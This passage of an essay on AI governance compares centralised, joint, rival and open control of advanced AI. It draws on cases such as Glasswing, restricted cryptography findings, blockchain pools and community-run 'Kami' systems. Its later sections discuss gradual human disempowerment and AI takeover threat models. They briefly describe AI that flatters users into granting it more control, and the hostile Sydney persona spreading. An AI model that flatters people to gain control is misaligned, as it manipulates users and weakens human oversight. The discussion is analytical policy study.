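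Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was inviting about 150 more organisations to join. As the model's sole controller, Anthropic could arrange this quickly and could still release the model later. If it had published the model, attackers could have searched for the same flaws from the first day.

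The number of flaws found doesn't show how much safer anyone became, because somebody has to fix each flaw and users have to install the fix. The benefit reached beyond the partners, since a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. But organisations with their own unusual systems, such as a small country's tax office, had to wait unless Anthropic chose them. The company used its own criteria to make a decision that affected national security. An outside body could have set those criteria without slowing the work much, if it had existed before the model did.

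Glasswing supports temporary central control over access to a dangerous ability. It supports permanent control much less, because the reason for restricting access weakens as the flaws are fixed and rivals build similar models.

### The encryption findings

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers were unaffected.

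The case for secrecy is strong here because publishing a method of attack would help attackers long before most defenders could respond. Replacing encryption across the internet takes years, and even the two companies did not expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027.

But secrecy makes the companies' reassurances hard to check. When Anthropic announced a different, theoretical attack on the newer standards a few days earlier, independent cryptographers judged it impractical. Outsiders could not assess the restricted findings in the same way. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages in which even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, while the prices of bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. Independent cryptographers could have examined the findings under a duty of confidentiality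 and published only their conclusions about the danger.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected to slowing such research because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). The US National Security Agency disputed reports that it had asked the companies to pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies cited Goldwasser in their defence because they had restricted the findings, not the research.

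Two companies made their discoveries separately, which supports Goldwasser's point and suggests that a third could do the same. A discovery of this kind therefore probably won't stay secret for long. Secrecy is then useful mainly for giving people time to replace the old encryption, and it would be a poor reason to delay doing so.

### The call for frontier controls

In September 2026, leaders from more than 30 mostly European countries, led by Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre, signed a call for stronger controls on the most advanced AI. They wanted compulsory testing before deployment, independent evaluation and incident reporting. They also proposed exploring a new international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

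Konstantinos Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the testing but has doubts about the institution. He points out that no single body runs the internet. One organisation develops technical standards, regional registries hand out numerical addresses, and ICANN coordinates domain names. After the Morris worm, a malicious program, disrupted much of the internet in 1988, countries and companies set up many separate emergency teams, and in 1990 a forum began to connect them. Komaitis wants AI institutes in many countries to test models and share their methods, so that a researcher in Nairobi could find a problem that evaluators in Silicon Valley had missed.

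A network like this would make it harder for one company or government to control what everyone knows about a model's risks, and it would survive if any one institute were captured. But the internet is less decentralised than the comparison suggests, because its naming system depends on a single root key. The emergency teams also dealt mostly with repairable damage. If one institute found that a model could help someone start a pandemic, sharing the finding with the others wouldn't stop the developer from releasing the model.

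Komaitis recognises that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, and he wants governments to set rules as well as share information, so the disagreement is narrower than his title implies. The network could do the testing, and an international institution with few powers could call states together when a test revealed something serious. The success of this arrangement would depend on whether any state could order the developer to stop, which neither proposal settles for a company in a country that refuses to sign.

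### Four arrangements compared

In the table, *joint control* means that several independent holders must agree before anyone uses the most important powers. *Several rivals* means that a few companies or states each control their own model, and *open diffusion* means that anyone can download the weights.

| | One controller | Joint control | Several rivals | Open diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
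| Abuse by the controller | Easiest | Requires several holders to collude | Rivals may expose or resist it | No controller, but owners of many chips gain most |
| Harmful release | Depends on one judgement | Least likely, if the holders judge independently | More likely with each extra rival | Has already happened if the model is dangerous |
| Ability to stop | Strong, if the controller is willing | Strong, if a few holders can halt the system | Each rival can stop only its own model | Each user can stop only their own copy |
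| Ability to patch | Fast, and reaches every user | Slower, unless holders allow emergency patches | Fast, but separate for each model | Reaches only users who accept the patch |
| Resilience | One theft, error or takeover affects everything | Survives the loss of some holders | Survives one failure, unless the models share a flaw | Highest |
| Speed | Fast decisions, less pressure to innovate | Slowest | Fast, with pressure to cut corners | Fast spread and experimentation |
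| Legitimacy | Weak, unless outsiders can overrule the controller | Strongest, if those affected help choose the holders | Users can switch, but have no vote | Open to all, but bystanders never agreed to the risk |

Centralised control works best when a single release could cause severe and lasting harm, defenders need time to prepare, and a decision is needed sooner than a committee could make it. Outsiders must also be able to inspect what the controller does and end its authority. Otherwise, centralising control replaces many possible sources of disaster with one that people can't remove. A restriction like Glasswing's would be easier to trust if an independent body had to renew it every few months.

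Joint control suits decisions that are hard to reverse but can wait for days or weeks, such as publishing a model's weights or starting a very large training run. The parties sharing control have to be independent of one another, and some of them should be able to halt the system quickly without everyone's agreement.

Having several rivals makes sense when people can repair most mistakes and the main worry is what a monopolist would do. The rivals need common safety rules so that careful ones don't lose to careless ones. A few rivals are probably enough to expose misconduct, and each additional one adds another chance of a wrongful release.

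Open diffusion is best for models whose worst likely misuse is limited, or whose abilities are already easy to get elsewhere. It offers the most protection to people who might otherwise depend on a hostile government or company. The case for it is weakest when attackers can use a new ability immediately and defenders need years to respond, as with the encryption findings.

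## Does distributed control stay distributed?

Control over AI can start out divided among several strong companies, or among thousands of owners of a shared model, and still end up with one party, even without a coup or a merger. This can happen when each customer chooses whichever provider seems best at the time, and each choice makes that provider a little more attractive to the next customer.

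### Why control gathers again

A provider pays the large cost of training a model only once. If a model costs $500 million to train, a provider with 100 million users must recover $5 from each, while a provider with one million must recover $500. The larger provider can charge less or spend more on its next model. It also has more data to learn from, and its customers build their other software and working habits around it.

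Shu and Wei combine these pressures in a formula for the appeal of provider *i*:

*Uᵢ* = *qᵢ*/*cᵢ* + *ηmᵢ*

Here *q* is the quality of the provider's work, *c* is its cost, *m* measures how well the work fits the customers' other tools, and *η* sets how much that fit matters. Quality and fit improve as the provider's share of the work grows. According to their proposition, if more appealing providers attract more work, the work eventually concentrates in the provider with the most lasting advantage.

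Suppose two providers start with 55% and 45% of the work, and in each round customers choose between them in proportion to their current shares raised to the power 1.5. The leader's next share is 0.55^1.5 / (0.55^1.5 + 0.45^1.5), or 57%. Because the exponent is greater than 1, the lead grows every round. After five rounds the leader has 82% of the work, even though customers preferred it only for its size.

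| Exponent | Leader's share after 5 rounds | Leader's share after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.2% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 1.1 | 58% | 79% |
| 1.5 | 82% | Almost 100% |

Control therefore concentrates only if customers respond more than proportionally to a provider's size. Shu and Wei assume only that work increases with appeal, which is too weak to guarantee concentration. If providers receive work in proportion to their appeal, and their appeal grows in proportion to the work, a 55–45 split never changes. The proposition holds for one rule they mention, the *softmax*, under which each extra unit of appeal multiplies a provider's odds of being chosen.

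They offer no data on how customers of AI companies behave. Recent competition suggests that a lead can be hard to turn into a monopoly. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and each new release gives customers a reason to consider switching. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, but its estimate draws on measurements by outside groups.

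Control can also become concentrated in one system inside an organisation, through the same small, sensible steps that turn provisional authority into lock-in. In Shu and Wei's example, a company first automates recommendations and eventually lets the system issue credentials.

### What happened to blockchains

Blockchains offer some of the longest-running tests of systems designed to have no controller. Bitcoin began in 2009, and anyone with a computer could join the miners who add entries to its record. But a small miner might wait years for a reward, so miners formed pools that share the income. In June 2014 one pool, GHash.io, briefly had more than half of Bitcoin's mining power, enough to block other people's payments or reverse its own recent ones. Many miners left, and the pool promised to stay below 40%. In 2023 and 2024 two other pools, Foundry USA and AntPool, together often produced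 about half of all new entries.

Ethereum replaced mining in September 2022 with *staking*, in which people deposit ether for the chance to check new entries and earn rewards. Someone staking alone needed at least 32 ether, worth about $50,000 at the time. A service called Lido let people join with less, and it soon held roughly 30% of all staked ether. A party controlling more than a third could stop the network from finalising transactions. In the summer of 2022, more than 99% of the votes cast by Lido's token-holders had been against limiting its growth, but its share had fallen to about a quarter by late 2025. Lido spreads its deposits among many operators, so it is less centralised than its share suggests, but its governance chooses most of those operators.

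Voting power is often more concentrated. In 2022 the analytics firm Chainalysis studied ten large *decentralised autonomous organisations* (DAOs), which token-holders run by voting, and found that in several of them fewer than 1% of holders had 90% of the voting power. That figure counts accounts rather than people, and an exchange's account may hold tokens for thousands of customers. In July 2024, a group of investors in Compound, the financial service with the slow votes described earlier, won approval to move about $24 million of Compound's tokens into a product the group controlled. It won by roughly 682,000 votes to 634,000, using under 7% of all tokens. The group dropped the plan after other members objected and negotiated with it.

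DeCenter (2024), a research centre at Princeton University, attributes part of the drift to the advantages of central services. These services are convenient and fast, can make decisions without a long vote, and can help customers who make mistakes. For example, a bank can reset a forgotten password, but someone who loses the only key to a blockchain account loses the money in it.

Technical skill also gives some members more power than others, even when the rules treat them as equals. Schneider's *Constitutional agents for online governance* describes Social.coop, a social network server that its members govern democratically. Its technical team is supposed to carry out the members' decisions, but sometimes does so very slowly or not at all. Schneider suggests giving an AI agent the administrator's powers and a constitution that the members write in ordinary language. This would help communities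 without programmers, but if most of them used one company's model, that company could influence how their constitutions were applied.

These DAOs give more votes to people with more tokens, so their voting figures are a poor guide to organisations that give each member one vote. The mining and staking pools are more relevant to AI, because people joined them for steadier income or less trouble, and users of a shared AI model would have similar reasons to let one company manage everything for them.

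### Alternatives that already work

*Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen (Decentralization Research Center, October 2026), draws on 36 interviews with people who build or study alternatives, and maps nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. They found that chip manufacturing and the training of the most advanced models are still concentrated, but that working systems exist in every other area, and that the alternatives do not depend on matching the leading models.

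This is good evidence that other ways of building AI are possible, but weaker evidence that they will spread. A system can work well and still have few users, and builders have reason to be hopeful about their own projects. Many alternatives also run on the same firms' chips or adapt models that a large company trained, so they still depend on the two concentrated activities.

Mozilla describes several such projects. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs offline on their phone, so no company can cut them off by closing a server. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. The Māori project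 may be safe from large rivals partly because there is little money in its market, and it would lose that protection if the market grew.

### A small AI for one community

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, want AI systems that are designed to stay small. They call such a system a *Kami*, which is short for Knowledge Artefact Management Intelligence and is also a Japanese word for a spirit, such as that of a particular river or forest. A Kami would serve one community and be accountable to it. In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, Tang lists the limits that would keep it small: caps on its resources, an expiry date, agreements not to expand, and a new democratic decision before any change in its task. Tang warns that without these limits, a Kami could suffer from "imperial creep".

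Stanger imagines a Kami at a county historical society. A resident tracing her grandmother's farm asks it about old deeds and newspapers, and each answer cites the box and folder where the source is kept. If she notices a misdated photograph, her correction goes into the society's archive. The Kami has a fixed amount of computing power and a three-year charter. If the society's board doesn't vote to renew the charter, the Kami shuts down, but the society keeps the archive.

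This design deals with lock-in better than most, because the records people depend on are separate from the AI that reads them. The society could replace the Kami with another system, or go back to a human archivist, without losing its history. Replacing a system that runs a power grid would be harder.

Stanger points to Taiwan as evidence that none of this is hypothetical. In 2024 Taiwan's government invited 447 citizens, chosen to represent the population, to discuss fraudulent online adverts that used faked videos of famous people. According to Tang, they met at 44 virtual tables, AI systems transcribed and summarised the discussions, and more than 85% supported the final proposals. Parliament changed the law within months. The episode shows that ordinary people can help write rules for technology companies, but not that a community can run its own AI for years and shut it down on schedule.

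Cosmos Institute asks who would belong to a Kami's community, which may be difficult to define. It points out that people who attend participatory meetings are often activists, academics and professionals rather than a fair sample of those affected. Somebody also has to pay for the machines, set common standards and settle disputes between communities. Tang proposes settling disputes through a federation with shared rules, in which a higher level steps in only when a lower one can't solve a problem. Whoever decides that a city can't solve its own problem would have considerable power over that city.

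### Can rules keep control spread out?

*Portability* lets people take their data to another provider. *Interoperability* lets rival services work together, so that someone who leaves one can still reach the people and tools there. New America's *Keys to a Healthier Digital Future* argues that freedom to move between services makes the market more competitive. Utah's Digital Choice Act, effective in July 2026, requires social networks to let users take their connections to a competitor. Stanger wants AI users to have a similar right to take the history and corrections that make a system useful to them.

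The two-provider example gives a rough idea of how much free movement would be needed. Suppose the exponent is 1.5, but a fifth of the work in each round is split equally between the two providers. The leader's share then levels off at about 84% instead of rising to almost everything. If more than a third of the work moves freely in this way, the shares drift back towards 50–50.

Portability mainly reduces the advantage of fit, the *m* in Shu and Wei's formula. The leader keeps any advantage in quality or cost, and easier switching may even bring it customers faster. Email has used a common standard since 1982, and anyone may run a server, yet a few companies such as Google and Microsoft handle much of the world's mail. Interoperability still protects their customers, who can switch providers and still write to the same people. Miners could similarly leave GHash.io within minutes in 2014.

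People can easily evade a cap on votes if the system has no way to identify them. Under *quadratic voting*, the number of votes a holder gets is the square root of the number of tokens they hold, so someone with 10,000 tokens has 100 votes. If they split the tokens evenly among 100 accounts, each account has 10 votes, for a total of 1,000. Preventing this requires an identity system, and whoever runs that system can decide who votes.

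Caps on compute are harder to evade because large collections of chips are difficult to hide. But Lido's vote suggests that when a cap is set matters. By the time a limit was about to affect Lido, the people who could impose it were those who gained from its growth. A federation of communities would do better to agree on caps at the start, before anyone knows which member will reach them.

Publicly provided AI gives people an alternative if private companies treat them badly. Stanger proposes that public libraries and other civic institutions host their own AI, beginning with 100 to 150 of them at a cost of $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, or about $10 million each. A full network would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five years. Its yearly cost would be about 2% of what the largest cloud companies are expected to spend on new infrastructure in 2026. She wants civil society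 to govern the network because universities increasingly depend on AI companies for computing power. Libraries would also need protection from their funders, since a government or donor that paid for all the machines could threaten to withdraw the money.

### Many institutions, little human influence

All these measures try to increase the number of parties with power. Kulveit and colleagues raise a deeper objection. Power could stay spread among thousands of companies and government agencies while people lost influence over all of them, because AI systems would do the work inside each one. This process, which they call *gradual disempowerment*, could happen without any AI system seeking power.

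They argue that institutions serve people reasonably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people to do the work and the thinking. About 60% of US output has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. A government likewise needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who may refuse to cooperate. If AI replaced people in these roles, they could still vote and shop, but institutions would have less reason to respond to their choices.

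Competition could shift decisions from people to AI even if most managers disliked it. Suppose firms with half of a market keep human review of important decisions and grow by 3% a year, while the other firms let AI decide and grow by 8%. After 30 years, the firms that kept human review would have only 19% of the market. Breaking up the largest firm wouldn't change this, because the smaller firms would face the same pressure.

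Culture has also depended on people. An idea that badly harmed its believers tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading an idea that left people worse off. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an emotional and hostile persona called Sydney. People wrote about Sydney so much that it entered later models' training data, and a few lines of instructions could make another company's model imitate it.

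Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on governments to correct the economy, and on voters to correct governments, can move the problem elsewhere. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people who lose their jobs no longer starve, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Some oil-rich states already raise most of their money without taxing their citizens, so they have less reason to listen to them.

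*Position* (2026) makes the same comparison and argues that governments should pass a tax on AI use before they lose the incentive to help their citizens. But the tax would make governments more dependent on AI for revenue. The paper also overstates the comparison by including Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and its example suggests that strong institutions can survive oil wealth if they come first.

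Dependence on AI would also make it harder to remove. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an economy that AI has sped up so much that firms need still more AI to keep up. Eventually, removing it from markets or infrastructure would risk collapse, and removing it from the army would leave the country exposed to attack.

Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring the problem, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions. They also suggest requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenue and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that adopted them alone could fall behind. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

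### Would people really lose control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people will own the AI companies by default, so the income will go to people even if nobody earns a wage. AI systems could invest on their owners' behalf, and governments could tax any income the systems kept. The heads of a few governments and companies would also have strong reasons to cooperate before they lost power, and truthful AI could warn them. The essay concludes that a scenario in which AI reliably serves its users but everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as one in which a small group gains extreme power or misaligned AI causes a catastrophe.

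This is a fairly strong reply to the claim that all people would lose power. It is much less reassuring for people who own no shares, because the likely alternative is rule by shareholders. Owners can also lose actual control while keeping formal ownership. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but he can't decide how to spend it. But English kings resisted losing that power, and Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed in 1649. This suggests that powerful people notice when they are losing control and fight back.

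The essay also outlines a version of gradual disempowerment that its author found more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. Many customers prefer AI that flatters them, and gradually adopt beliefs that justify giving it more control. Truthful AI is available, but these customers treat its warnings as an attack on their status. Having many providers would not help, because they would compete to supply what people wanted.

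In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out political conflict and include only feedback that makes the problem worse. Workers can organise, voters can turn against AI, and countries can adopt it at different speeds. Jedlička expects the anticipation of powerful AI to cause major upheaval before the technology arrives. That upheaval would make a smooth decline less likely, but it might also end with a government taking emergency powers over AI.

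People will resist only if they realise that they are losing something. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that they may not realise it, because culture shapes the preferences by which people judge culture. If AI gradually changes what people want, boycotts and elections will reflect the changed wishes. This is a serious difficulty, but not every change in people's views is a loss of control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, points out that deferring to AI isn't necessarily harmful. The harm depends on whether people end up with a distorted picture of reality, or with judgements and actions that aren't really their own.

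Handing decisions to AI could increase people's control over what matters to them. A patient who lets a surgeon operate gives up control of the operation in order to get well. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly holds that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, notes that even if AI could seize vast power, it would not follow that people would be disempowered. But a patient can usually choose another surgeon. On Pettit's account, people who could not replace their AI systems would be dominated, even if those systems treated them well.

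*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore sets a stricter test for permanent disempowerment: people must have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. A country whose tax office runs entirely on AI would not meet this test if voters could still change the tax rules and the government could replace the system.
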